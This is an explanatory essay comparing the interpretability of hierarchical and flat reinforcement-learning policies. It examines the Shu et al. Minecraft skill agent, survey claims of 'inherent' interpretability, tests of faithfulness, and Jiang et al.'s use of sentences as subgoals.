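# How interpretable are hierarchical reinforcement-learning policies compared with flat ones?

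## Flat and hierarchical policies, and what it means to interpret one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state (s), and takes an action (a). It then receives a number, called the reward, and the next state. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less because the sum multiplies a reward i steps away by γ^i, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that comes 99 steps from now counts as about 0.37.

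Most policies today are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a few million weights why a robot turned left. One proposed solution is to split the policy into two levels, so that the upper level picks something a person can name ("open the door") and the lower level works out the movements. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, one of the first surveys of its field, wrote that a two-level policy in a 2017 Minecraft experiment learned more efficiently than an undivided one, generalised well to new environments and "was inherently interpretable". A policy could easily have one of these three properties without the other two.

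### One level or two

In its simplest form, a policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that does different tasks on request also needs the instruction or goal g as input, so its policy becomes π(a | s, g). In the same kitchen, "fetch the cup" and "close the drawer" require different movements. A flat policy maps the state and instruction directly to a primitive action, the smallest action the environment accepts, such as "turn left" or a torque at one joint. Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017) use "flat" in this sense in *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, the paper on the Minecraft experiment.

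Many current robot policies have this form. *FurnitureVLA* (2026), a system for assembling furniture with two arms, starts from a policy that takes camera images, readings of the robot's posture and a sentence, and outputs a short sequence of future movements. Each movement is 14 numbers for the position and grip of both arms. The policy has no named steps between the sentence and these numbers.

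A hierarchical policy puts something there. Its high-level policy (papers also call it the controller, meta-policy, global policy or planner) picks a skill or a subgoal, and its low-level policy turns that choice into primitive actions. The standard formal account comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, whose word for a reusable behaviour is an option. An option consists of:

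- a policy of its own, which picks actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there;
- an initiation set, the states in which the option may start.

Their example is opening a door. The option's policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it; the termination condition is met when the door is open; and the initiation set contains only states with a door in them. A primitive action counts as an option that always lasts one step. In the simplest arrangement, the high-level policy μ picks an option, the option runs until β ends it, and μ picks again.

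Sutton and colleagues also observe that every policy over options, μ, determines a policy over primitive actions, which they write flat(μ). This makes the contrast less stark, since a record of only what a hierarchical agent sees and does looks like that of any other agent. But flat(μ) usually needs a memory. In the same hallway, the agent turns left while "go to the kitchen" is running and right while "go to the bedroom" is running, so the current state alone does not determine the probability of each action. An observer therefore cannot always tell from the agent's behavior which option is running, which is a decent reason to display it.

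The high-level policy need not choose from a fixed list. In a second common design it outputs a subgoal, some intermediate result for the low-level policy to reach. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the design in one line:

π(a | s, g) = π_l(a | s, ω), with ω drawn from π_h(· | s, g)

Here π_h is the high-level policy, which sees the state and the final goal and outputs ω. Unlike a flat policy, the low-level policy π_l sees only the state and ω, never the final goal. *FurnitureVLA* does something similar by splitting the assembly into subtasks and giving its network one subtask at a time instead of the whole task, with a learned progress signal that triggers each switch. However, many systems that use ω, particularly those that learn from recorded data, draw a new ω at every time step. They have no termination rule and don't commit to an ω, so anyone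 trying to follow their choices must read a record as long as the episode.

Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a long overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, mention index numbers, vectors, target states, pieces of code and sentences as forms ω can take. For a human reader, the form of ω matters more than whether there is a hierarchy at all, since "skill 7" means nothing until somebody has watched that skill a few times. Klissarov and colleagues also hold that hierarchy depends on the learning algorithm rather than the architecture. A single undivided network can carry options implicitly in its weights, so it can have a hierarchy without showing the reader any labels.

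### What the hierarchy is for

Klissarov and colleagues name five benefits that a hierarchy may bring.

Exploration comes first. An agent that tries out whole behaviours covers more ground than one that tries out single twitches. With eight primitive actions there are 8^100 possible sequences of a hundred steps, roughly a 1 followed by ninety zeros; with six skills and five choices there are 7,776. (The comparison flatters the hierarchy. Somebody has to supply the six skills, and the best sequence may be one that they cannot produce.)

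Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier decisions led to a late reward, and it is easier with five decisions to consider than with a hundred. Transfer means reusing a skill in a new setting, as when a door-opening skill learned in one building may work in the next. Planning means using a model of the environment to predict what actions will lead to before taking them. A model that predicts the outcome of a whole skill needs fewer predictions to cover the same stretch of time than one that predicts each step, so fewer errors accumulate.

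The fifth benefit is interpretability. Their example is a robot whose skills are "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", which a person can follow and correct far more easily than a stream of forces at the joints. They note, however, that not all hierarchical algorithms produce interpretable behaviour. Their chart of fifteen families of methods and the benefits each one serves has columns for credit assignment, exploration and transfer, but none for interpretability. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, explains that researchers built hierarchical policies for performance and generalisation, and only later thought of using them as explanations. The survey lists 20 hierarchical works as "inherently understandable", alongside rule lists and decision trees, but counts only 12 of them as focusing on interpretability.

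Hierarchy also has drawbacks. Restricting an agent to a fixed set of skills may rule out the optimal policy, which primitive actions alone can always express. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, where a ready-made door-opening skill fails. If nobody supplies the skills, finding them can take more data and computation than solving the task with a flat agent. So when a hierarchical agent is reported to learn faster, we still need to know where its skills came from and how much work it took to get them. We also need controlled comparisons to tell whether the gain came from the two levels or from something else in the training.

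### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, criticized papers for repeatedly calling their models interpretable without defining the word. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined. Puiutta and Veith define interpretability as the ability to extract or generate explanations of a model's decisions and present them so that non-experts understand, "to, ultimately, enable them to predict a model's behaviour".

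The ending is the demanding part because an explanation can fail to meet it. One test is to show people the explanation, ask them what the agent will do next, and count the right answers. Yet they found only five methods, of the thirteen in their survey, with any evaluation of how satisfying or useful the explanations were to users. The hierarchical policy that they call inherently interpretable is not one of the five.

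Their survey sorts explanations in two ways, first by when the explanation arises. An intrinsic (or inherently interpretable) model is supposed to be its own explanation, whereas post-hoc interpretation explains a finished model with a separate tool, often a simpler copy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) takes the post-hoc approach. It reports a fidelity score for its simpler policies, which is the share of states in which the copy and the original pick the same action. It also asked thirty people with some training in reinforcement learning to infer which action a decision tree would choose in the game Ms. Pac-Man. Because they were predicting the tree's actions, their answers apply to the original network only to the extent that the tree matches it.

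The other way is by scope: a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, and a local one covers a particular decision. Puiutta and Veith classify hierarchical policies as intrinsic and local. "Local" seems right, because a label such as "open the door" explains what the agent is doing now but not what it would do elsewhere. "Intrinsic" is harder to defend on their own terms, since they explain it as a restriction on the model's complexity, with the decision tree as the standard case. A hierarchy of neural networks has no such restriction and, if anything, has more parts than a flat network. Its readable part is the message that passes from one level to the other.

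Simulatability is how well a person can work out what the model will do. In Lipton's strict version, the person takes the input and the parameters and steps through the whole calculation in reasonable time. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) develop a distinction Lipton hinted at, between how hard it is to compute a single action and how hard it is to read the entire policy. They rewrite every policy as a plain step-by-step program, then use the computing time per action and the program's size in bytes as stand-ins for human effort. One of their example policies drives a small car up a hill. It computes three weighted sums of the car's position and velocity and takes the action with the largest sum, which a person can do by hand. The two measures can differ greatly for a big decision tree, because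 computing one action requires following only a single path from root to leaf, while the whole tree may have thousands of nodes. Lipton concluded that no class of model is inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree can be less interpretable than a compact neural network.

A hierarchical neural policy is not simulatable in the strict sense at either level, because a person cannot work through its calculations, such as those for a joint torque, by hand. A hierarchy has a fair chance of being simulatable in a looser sense, where people predict behavior from what they are shown rather than from the weights. For example, someone who sees "open the door" can predict that the hand will end up at the knob. Another of Lipton's notions, decomposability, perhaps describes the appeal of hierarchies best. It means that each part of the model has a plain-language meaning. In a hierarchy with named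 skills, the large parts have such meanings, but the components inside them do not.

The discussion so far concerns what the reader gets out of an explanation, not whether the explanation is correct. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. They imagine a question-answering system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights accompany right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness.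 They also insist that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it with the same tests that a post-hoc explanation has to pass. They do not expect perfect faithfulness, so they ask for it to be measured by degree rather than as a yes or no.

For a hierarchical policy, faithfulness depends on whether the stated skill or subgoal influences the actions, and whether those actions carry out the skill or reach the subgoal.

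In the formula with ω, the design nearly guarantees influence. Many robot systems, however, also give the low-level policy the camera images and the original instruction, and then nothing in training forces it to use the plan. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) measure influence by intervention, changing one thing while holding the rest fixed. Their planner outputs waypoints, which are target positions for the arm. To measure sensitivity, they change only the waypoint and compare the resulting change in the actions with the change from redrawing the random noise in the action generator. A ratio near zero means that the low-level policy ignores the waypoint. To measure utility, they erase the waypoint's target during the task and see how far the success rate falls. They want both measures along with the plain success rate, because a policy can react strongly to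 its waypoints and still fail at the task.

It is easiest to check whether the actions achieve a subgoal in simulation. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a robustness test for household robots, writes each task as an ordered list of subgoals and checks each one against the simulator's state, for instance whether the object is now in its target container. These checks don't depend on the policy's own assessment. When a check fails, either level can be at fault. *TouchWorld* (2026), a system for dexterous robot hands, distinguishes a planner that selects the wrong subtask for the scene from one that selects the right subtask but specifies something outside the low-level policy's training.

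### Four questions and a five-line trace

Put together, these notions give four questions to ask of any hierarchical policy:

1. Which skill is running?
2. Why did the high-level policy choose it?
3. How does the low-level policy carry it out?
4. Is the label true of the behaviour?

An invented case shows how unevenly the answers come. An agent in a simulated house has the instruction "water the plant". It takes 100 primitive actions ("forward", "turn left", "close gripper" and so on), grouped into five skill calls. The trace, the readable record of which skills ran and in what order, looks like this:

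| Steps | Skill |
|---|---|
| 1–22 | go to the kitchen |
| 23–31 | pick up the watering can |
| 32–49 | fill the can |
| 50–88 | carry the can to the plant |
| 89–100 | pour |

A flat agent with the same behaviour would leave a hundred lines of "forward" and "turn left", and a patient reader might or might not work out what it was doing. With the hierarchical agent, the reader can immediately see which skill is running at every step. At step 60 the agent is carrying the can to the plant, so the reader can predict that it will keep heading for the plant until it gets there or the skill ends.

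The trace doesn't show why the agent chose each step, so we can't tell from it whether the agent would have gone to the tap if the can had already been full. The high-level policy might check the water level, or every can in training might have started out empty, so that the policy simply learned to follow "pick up" with "fill". Both policies produce the same five-line trace. To tell them apart, someone has to start an episode with a full can or look inside the high-level policy. Looking inside helps only if the policy is legible, like a short list of rules.

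The trace contains almost no information about execution. The walk to the plant took 39 steps, but the trace doesn't show whether the agent walked down a long hallway, detoured around the table or collided with it. The nine steps of "pick up the watering can" may contain one clean grasp or several attempts. Labelling conventions can deliberately leave out such details. The annotation protocol of *Innata-0* (2026), a robot-learning system, groups two missed grasps and the successful one that follows into a single subtask. This is sensible for preparing training data, but someone who reads only the labels can't tell that the first two grasps missed.

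The labels may also be inaccurate. "Fill the can" ended at step 49, but an option may end because it reached its goal or because it ran out of time (Sutton and colleagues allow for timeouts), and the line is the same in both cases. If the can was empty, the agent carried it across the house and tipped it over the plant, under five labels that all look fine. Checking the simulator's state at step 49 would catch this, but it would not show whether the labels affect what the agent does. Testing that would mean rewinding to step 50, replacing "carry the can to the plant" with "go to the front door", and letting the agent run with everything else unchanged. If it still walks to the plant, the original label described the walk but did not help cause it.

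## A Minecraft agent that names its skills

Shu and colleagues' 2017 agent produces real traces of this kind, made up of phrases such as "Find blue" and "Get blue". It acts in two small rooms in the block-building game Minecraft. Each episode begins with the agent and some coloured blocks in the same room. The agent sees a first-person image of 84 by 84 pixels and has eight primitive actions: four for moving, two for turning, "pick up" and "put down".

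Every instruction consists of a skill and a colour. "Find blue" means walking up to a blue block, "Get blue" means picking one up, "Put blue" means putting it down, and "Stack blue" means placing one blue block on another. With four skills and six colours, there are 24 tasks.

The agent learns the skills in that order. It starts with π_0, a flat network already trained on the "Find" tasks. Stage 1 adds "Get" and produces policy π_1, stage 2 adds "Put" and produces π_2, and stage 3 adds "Stack" and produces π_3. Each new policy can call the previous one, so the finished agent has four levels rather than two.

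### Inside one level

The policy at stage k, written π_k, has four sub-policies:

- The base policy is π_{k−1}, the entire agent from the previous stage.
- The instruction policy picks a phrase g′ for the base policy to carry out, such as "Find blue". It draws the skill word and the colour word separately.
- The augmented flat policy picks a primitive action directly, for those parts of a new task that no earlier skill covers.
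- The switch policy decides which route to take. Its output e is 0 for the base policy and 1 for the augmented flat policy.

One equation combines them:

π_k(a | s, g) = π_{k−1}(a | s, g′)^(1−e) × π_aug(a | s, g)^e

The exponents only select which policy acts. Anything to the power 0 is 1, so when e = 0 the right-hand factor drops out and the base policy picks the action. When e = 1 the left-hand factor drops out and the augmented flat policy picks it. The augmented flat policy receives the original instruction g, say "Stack blue", but the base policy receives only the phrase g′ and has no other information about the task.

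The equation describes single time steps. In practice, once the agent calls the base policy, that policy keeps control until it finishes or reaches a step limit. The level above chooses again only after that.

The switch, instruction and augmented flat policies are thin final layers on top of a larger network. That network processes the image and the two-word instruction, then feeds both into a 256-unit LSTM, a type of neural network with memory.

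### A grammar learned from successes

Some sequences of skills make no sense, such as putting down a block that the agent hasn't picked up. To capture such regularities, Shu and colleagues add a stochastic temporal grammar, which is a table of how likely each choice is to follow the previous one. Each choice consists of a value of the switch and a phrase. For each task g, the grammar gives the probability q(e, g′ | g) of each possible first choice and the probability ρ(e_t, g′_t | e_{t−1}, g′_{t−1}, g) of each later choice given the one before it.

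All these probabilities start out uniform. After each success, the algorithm re-estimates them from the successful episodes so far, essentially by counting how often one choice followed another. The grammar then serves as a prior, meaning that it shifts the network's probabilities toward sequences that have worked before:

adjusted π_inst(g′_t) ∝ π_inst(g′_t | s_t, g) × ρ(e_t = 0, g′_t | e_{t−1}, g′_{t−1}, g)

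The symbol ∝ means that the products still need rescaling to sum to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is working on "Stack blue" and has just finished "Get blue". The network gives 0.5 each to "Find blue" and "Put blue". In past successes "Find blue" usually came next, so the grammar gives it 0.8 and gives "Put blue" 0.1. The products are 0.40 and 0.05, which rescale to about 0.89 and 0.11. The agent will probably look for a second block before putting the first one down.

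The switch gets a similar adjustment, with ρ summed over all the phrases, but the choice of primitive actions does not.

A person could read this table directly, unlike anything else that goes into the agent's choices. It would partly explain why the agent chose a skill, by showing that the skill was what usually came next when things went well. The rest of the explanation is in the network's half of the product. Shu and colleagues introduce the grammar to make learning faster and more accurate, and don't use it when they discuss interpretability.

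### Rewards and practice

The agent gets a reward of +1 for completing its task and −0.5 for issuing a phrase that the base policy cannot carry out in that game, such as "Find red" when there is no red block. Otherwise the reward is 0. Any non-zero reward ends the episode. Applying the penalty requires checking each phrase against the contents of the room. A flat agent issues no phrases, so it never gets this extra information.

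Each stage of training follows a two-phase curriculum. In phase one, the agent practises only tasks from the previous stage. The base policy can already do them, but the new level has to learn to pass tasks such as "Find blue" down to it. Phase two begins once the average reward on the old tasks, measured over the last 200 episodes of each, exceeds 0.9. New tasks are then added to the old ones, and the agent learns which parts of them it can leave to earlier skills and which need primitive actions.

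Training the three new sub-policies together proved unstable, so the algorithm updates one for 500 iterations while the other two stay fixed, then moves on to the next. It also trains two value functions, which estimate future reward and guide the updates. The levels below, including the base policy, stay fixed throughout.

### "Stack blue", step by step

Here is how the finished agent stacks two blue blocks in the example that Shu and colleagues give:

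1. π_3 receives "Stack blue". It outputs "Get blue" and hands control to π_2.
2. π_2 carries out "Get blue" in two steps. It outputs "Find blue", and the levels below walk the agent to a blue block. It then takes a primitive action, "turn left".
3. Control returns to π_3, which outputs "Find blue" again, this time to locate a second blue block.
4. π_3 outputs "Put blue", which takes one primitive action, "put down". The blocks are stacked and the agent gets its +1.

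The top-level trace is "Get blue, Find blue, Put blue", and a reader who wants more detail can expand "Get blue" to see its two steps. *Thinking out Loud*, a blog post from Salesforce, where the research took place, gives the same breakdown. It describes "Get blue" as finding and picking up a block, but neither account lists "pick up" among the steps.

In a video accompanying the post, the current top-level phrase appears below the agent's view of the room, and the plan is shown alongside as it unfolds. Some phrases appear twice in a row because, Salesforce explains, the level above has learned to call a sub-policy again when it runs out of time. A reader who knows this can tell from "Find blue, Find blue" that the first search failed. There was no such sign of a failed attempt in the plant-watering agent's trace.

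A trace can also be shorter than expected. In one of the sample plans, the agent is already facing the target block when it receives a "Get" instruction, and π_1 takes only primitive actions without calling the base policy.

### Does the hierarchy make learning faster?

Shu and colleagues compared learning speed at stage 1, when the agent can find blocks and has to learn to pick them up. Their flat baseline was a single network that started from π_0 and continued training on the new task set. The hierarchical agent used the same π_0 as its base policy. They also trained three versions of the hierarchical agent, each missing one component: the grammar, the alternating updates, or the separate value function for the switch. All four hierarchical agents converged within 22,000 episodes. The flat policy's average reward was still below 0.8 by then.

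None of the three missing ingredients can be essential to this result, since the agent converged without each of them. The explanation must lie in something all four versions share, which could be the division into levels, the frozen base policy or the penalty for impossible phrases. The two-phase curriculum also matters, since the agent converged faster with it than without it in a separate comparison. The paper does not specify whether the flat baseline practised in two phases.

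Counting in episodes may also favour the hierarchy. In the pseudocode, every level has a step limit T, and a single step can be a complete call to the level below, which has its own limit. If T were 20 at two levels, an episode could contain up to 400 primitive actions, compared with 20 for a flat agent with the same limit. The paper gives neither the limits nor the number of primitive actions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

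The reward scale adds a smaller uncertainty. Shu and colleagues rescaled all rewards to between 0 and 1 for a fair comparison but did not give the formula. If the rescaling was linear, an episode that achieved nothing would count as 0.33 for the hierarchical policy, whose original range starts at −0.5, and as 0 for the flat policy.

The evidence is stronger at stage 3. The flat policy had great difficulty converging on the full set of 24 tasks, even after four days of training, whereas the hierarchical agent reached a success rate of 95.5% on "Stack". It's hard to attribute such a difference to the scale of a graph. But there is no training time for the hierarchical agent to compare with the four days, and freezing, the penalty and the curriculum may have affected this result too.

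People chose the four skills, named them and decided the order in which the agent would learn them. That order, "Find, Get, Put, Stack", is very helpful because finding a block is part of getting it, and stacking uses all three earlier skills. Salesforce describes the method as discovering the relations between skills "without human input". This is true in the sense that nobody programmed "Get" to begin with "Find", so the agent had to learn that. Shu and colleagues are more cautious. They acknowledge relying on "weak supervision from humans" to define the skills for each stage, and leave automating this to future work. They expect their main conclusions to hold for other orders, but report no experiments with them.

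Later work in Minecraft suggests that named skills are neither necessary for long tasks nor reliably the best choice. Finding diamonds takes thousands of low-level actions, yet *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 3, which has no named skills, learned to do it from scratch in 1,400 hours of play. An earlier agent, also without named skills, needed 194,000 hours of reinforcement learning in addition to imitating human players, although it also learned to make diamond pickaxes. The difference between these two agents is not due to hierarchy, and it is far larger than any difference that Shu and colleagues measured.

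*OpenHA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of intermediate action across hundreds of Minecraft tasks. Some were descriptions of movements ("go forward"), some combined a verb with a position on the screen, and others were codes learned from data. No kind was best on every task. So even when a hierarchy helps, the most readable labels may not give the best performance.

### Does it generalise better?

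In one test of generalisation, Shu and colleagues trained both kinds of policy in rooms with a single block, always of the colour named in the instruction. Both were nearly perfect at "Get" in these rooms. When the researchers added blocks of other colours, the hierarchical agent still succeeded 94% of the time, but the flat agent's success rate fell to 29%, roughly what it would achieve by choosing at random among three or four blocks.

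In a room with one block, an agent can earn the full reward while ignoring the colour word, and the flat policy seems to have learned to ignore it. Shu and colleagues argue that the hierarchical agent did better because it learned to give its base policy the right instructions, and so inherited that policy's concept of items. However, the flat policy also started from π_0, so it should have had the same concept. The difference is that further training could overwrite what the flat policy had learned, while the hierarchical agent's base policy was frozen.

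Freezing may therefore explain much of the gap between 94% and 29%, though no experiment in the paper isolates its effect. Researchers could test this by adding a hierarchical agent whose base policy continues to train in the one-block rooms and a flat agent with part of its network frozen.

The penalty probably helped too. In a room with one blue block, the hierarchical agent loses half a point for the phrase "Find red". Training therefore favours an instruction policy that gets the colour word right, even in a room where the flat agent can ignore that word without losing points.

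In another test, Shu and colleagues removed the wall between the two rooms. Both policies had trained only with the wall in place. These are the success rates before and after:

| Task | Hierarchical, small room | Hierarchical, big room | Flat, small room | Flat, big room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 0.995 | 0.723 | 0.980 | 0.515 |
| Get | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.965 | 0.450 |
| Put | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
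| Stack | 0.955 | 0.613 | no result | no result |

In the small room, the two policies perform almost equally on every task for which both have a score, although the flat policy took longer to learn "Get". In the big room, the hierarchical agent leads by about 0.2 on both "Find" and "Get", but its own success rate is lower than in the small room by 0.27 on "Find", 0.32 on "Get" and 0.34 on "Stack". It is fair to say that the hierarchical agent generalises better than the flat policy on "Find" and "Get", but "generalises well" is generous, because in the big room it fails to find the block more than a quarter of the time.

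Shu and colleagues attribute the lead mainly to retries. An agent trained in a small room often needs more than one attempt to reach the target in a big room, so the upper level keeps calling the same skill until it succeeds. As a rough estimate, one independent second attempt would raise a policy's chance of finding the block from 0.515 to 1 − 0.485², or about 0.76, and its success rate on "Get" from 0.450 to about 0.70. Both figures are higher than the hierarchical agent's actual scores. Real attempts are not independent, because the second begins where the first ended, but retries alone could plausibly produce the entire lead.

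Retrying is a real benefit, and a hierarchy with skills that end makes it easy. But retrying may not require a hierarchy. A timer could restart a flat policy and clear its memory whenever it runs out of time. The paper has no such baseline, so we can't tell whether the upper level contributes anything beyond another attempt.

The frozen base policy also has a drawback. Wang and colleagues warn that a low-level policy trained separately can become a bottleneck for the whole agent, and the scores in the big room fit this warning. "Get" and "Stack" both depend on finding blocks, and neither does better than "Find". Because π_0 is frozen, training the upper levels cannot teach it to search a larger room.

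### What a reader of the plans can tell

The evidence for interpretability is a short passage and a figure with sample plans, which Shu and colleagues describe as typical. They report no test of whether people could predict the agent's actions from the plans.

The agent's design does give its plans two strengths. Its phrases are ordinary words, chosen by people before training, so nobody has to watch "skill 7" to work out what it does. The base policy also depends on these phrases, because it receives g′ and never g. Changing "Find blue" to "Find red" therefore changes its only description of the task. Some newer designs give up this second property. In the Chain of Action method that Wang and colleagues propose, a single network first writes an intermediate action and then generates the primitive action with the original instruction still in its input, so it could in principle follow the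 instruction and ignore the intermediate action.

Shu and colleagues go further in their abstract, writing that since the agent can use earlier skills only through their descriptions, it "can always provide a human-interpretable description of its choices". "Always" is too strong, because whenever the switch policy outputs e = 1, the agent bypasses the named skills and the augmented flat policy outputs a primitive action. That action has a name, such as "turn left", but no phrase gives its purpose. A policy whose switch always output 1 would be an ordinary flat policy, with no skills in its trace.

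Training does little to prevent this, because the reward for success is the same whichever route the agent takes. Phase one of the curriculum encourages the agent to use the base policy, but the grammar records whatever worked, including runs of primitive actions. The paper does not report what share of the finished agent's actions come from the augmented flat policy, which is the share its phrases leave unexplained.

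Even when the agent outputs a phrase, the reader can't see why the agent chose it. A network with a 256-unit memory makes the choice, and the grammar adjusts it. In the "Stack blue" example, the agent might output "Find blue" because it is holding a block and needs another, or merely because "Find" usually comes after "Get", and the plan would be the same either way. Execution is no clearer, because the lowest-level policy, π_0, is a flat network that turns images into movements.

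The best evidence that the phrases accurately describe the agent's behaviour comes from the test with extra blocks, which Shu and colleagues present as a test of generalisation. The agent gets the right block 94% of the time with others present, so the colour in the instruction must be guiding its behaviour. In the one-block training rooms, "Find blue" could have meant only "go to the block", and the agent would have behaved the same way. This evidence has limits, because "Find" fails in 28% of episodes in the big room, and the phrase still appears on the screen in those episodes.

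Current Minecraft agents have the same weakness. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that hierarchical agents still connect their decisions through language goals and skills, as well as visual targets and learned codes. It recommends distinguishing a plan's validity from its grounding, or roughly, whether the plan makes sense from whether it works in the actual scene. A reader can tell from the words alone that "Get blue, Find blue, Put blue" makes sense in any room with two blue blocks, but has to watch the agent to know whether "Find blue" took it to a blue block.

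### How the plans became "inherently interpretable"

In their 2020 survey, Puiutta and Veith classed methods as intrinsic or post-hoc and as global or local, and described one method from each of the four combinations in detail. They chose Shu and colleagues' method as the intrinsic and local example because it was the only one they had classed that way.

They say the method is novel because each task has a human instruction and the agent can reach its learned skills only through these instructions, "making its policies and decisions inherently human-interpretable". This repeats the reasoning in the original abstract and extends the conclusion. Readable instructions make the communication between levels readable, but they don't explain the policies on either side or why the agent decided to send one instruction rather than another.

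The survey's summary ends by repeating the original paper's conclusions about faster learning and good generalisation, but it changes the one about interpretability. Shu and colleagues wrote that their model "is capable of composing hierarchical plans in an interpretable manner", which describes the plans, while the survey calls the model itself inherently interpretable. No new experiment supported the change, and nothing in the original paper meets the survey's own standard that explanations should ultimately let people predict what a model will do. The summary also omits the success rates, so readers can't see that the success rate of the agent that "could generalize well" fell by about a third on "Get" and "Stack" in the bigger room.

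The classification is also hard to reconcile with Puiutta and Veith's claim, in the same survey, that intrinsic models usually perform worse because they have to be simple. The hierarchical agent supposedly avoids this trade-off by being both more interpretable and more capable than the flat one. A less surprising explanation is that the agent was never simple, and that it is easier to read because people supplied the labels.

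A small piece of evidence suggests that the plans are easier to misread than the word "inherently" implies. Puiutta and Veith list the steps of "Stack" as find, get and put, but the original figure, which they reproduce, shows get, find and put, where "find" refers to the second block. In their order, the agent would pick up one block and put it down again, with no second block to put it on.

Saulières repeats the argument in a newer and much larger survey, which calls this agent's skills interpretable "due to their description" and gives "Get object o" as the example. The survey later recommends hierarchical reinforcement learning as one of several areas that "bring interpretability by default". But by the survey's own definition, a policy is inherently understandable when looking at it is enough to explain each decision, as with a set of rules or an equation. The policy that carries out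 "Get blue" is a neural network, so looking at it means looking at its weights. "Get blue" is the network's input, and it describes the result that people trained the network to produce.

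## Sentences as subgoals in an object-arranging task

Shu and colleagues' Minecraft agent has only 24 two-word instructions. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) argue roughly, in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that these instructions are not diverse enough for language to have an advantage over numbering. They built a hierarchy whose subgoals are whole sentences, then replaced the sentences with codes to see what the words had contributed.

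They expected words to help because language is compositional, meaning that the sense of a sentence depends on its parts and their order. Someone who understands "red", "ball" and "behind" can follow a new sentence that combines them.

### Five balls and two levels

The agent acts in a simulated scene with five balls, coloured cyan, purple, green, blue and red. Each primitive action pushes one ball in one of eight directions, so there are 40 possible actions. In a harder version, the agent sees only a small image and picks one of 100 grid positions and one of the eight directions, for a total of 800 possible actions.

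There are three main tasks. In the first, ten relations must hold at once, such as the red ball being to the right of the purple one. In the second, the balls must be in a fixed order of colours from left to right. In the third, four balls must surround the fifth. The agent loses 10 points at every step until the whole arrangement is right. In the first task, this means it gets no credit for satisfying nine of the ten relations, and random pushing almost never satisfies all ten.

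The high-level policy receives the scene and picks one of 80 sentences. The low-level policy receives the scene and the sentence, makes five pushes, and returns control to the high-level policy. It does not receive the overall task. Each sentence is a question, such as "There is a green sphere; are there any rubber cyan balls behind it?", and the low-level policy's goal is to make the answer yes.

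Such a sentence is true of many arrangements, since the cyan ball can be anywhere behind the green one. A reader of the trace knows which relation the agent is working on, but not which of the two balls it will push or what will happen to the other three.

### Learning from accidental successes

The low-level policy trains first. It gets a reward of 1 when a push turns its current instruction from false to true, and 0 otherwise. Early in training this rarely happens, so Jiang and colleagues adapted an existing trick called hindsight experience replay, in which an agent that misses its goal stores the attempt as a success at reaching wherever it ended up. Their version uses sentences:

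1. The agent has the instruction to get a cyan ball behind the green one. Its push instead moves the red ball to the right of the blue one, and it earns nothing.
2. A program lists every sentence that was false before the push and is true after it.
3. For each of these sentences, the algorithm stores a copy of the push with that sentence as the instruction and a reward of 1.
4. Earlier pushes also get some credit. The algorithm copies them with sentences that came true later in the episode, and multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each step in between, so a push three steps early earns about 0.73.

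This relabelling lets the agent learn something about "red to the right of blue" from an episode in which it was not given that instruction. Without relabelling, the agent performed poorly.

### Comparisons with other learners

When the agents received the exact positions of the balls, the hierarchical agent learned all three tasks, and the flat learner, which used the standard Double DQN algorithm, learned two. Two other hierarchical methods, HIRO and Option-Critic, failed to learn a reasonable policy for any of the tasks. HIRO's subgoals here were target coordinates for the five balls. Option-Critic has to discover its own skills from the task reward, and Jiang and colleagues tried it with 8, 16 and 32 options. When the agents saw only images, the hierarchical agent still learned all three tasks and the flat one made no progress.

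The learning curves include the steps spent training the low-level policy, so the hierarchy got no uncounted training, but it did get extra information. One reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, where the paper was published, objected that most of the gain probably came from relabelling, and that the comparison was unfair because the other methods had no access to the program that checks whether a sentence is true.

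The objection seems right. In a second environment, where the agent crafts items, Jiang and colleagues used fewer than 20 skills and gave each its own network, so no policy took a sentence as input. Their method still learned much faster than an earlier hierarchical one, which they attribute to both relabelling and the reuse of old experience. In the ball tasks, a fairer flat baseline would have received some reward for each of the ten relations as it came true. Without that baseline, the flat learner's failure is weak evidence that the two levels were necessary.

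### Sentences against codes

The experiments on the low-level policy alone are more informative, because the sentences and their replacements had the same relabelling and truth checks.

The simplest replacement for sentences was to number the instructions, so that no two had anything in common. With a small set of instructions, numbers worked as well as sentences or better, which suggests that words did little to help the Minecraft agent learn its 24 tasks. Jiang and colleagues then gave each of their 600 instructions up to 20 interchangeable numbers, 12,000 in all, and performance fell sharply. When they used synonyms and paraphrases to expand the 600 sentences to more than 10,000, the agent that read sentences learned faster than before.

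Another replacement kept the words but discarded their order. The agent using it improved quickly at first, then levelled off at about 8 fulfilled instructions per episode of 100 pushes, because it couldn't tell "a red ball behind a green ball" from "a green ball behind a red ball".

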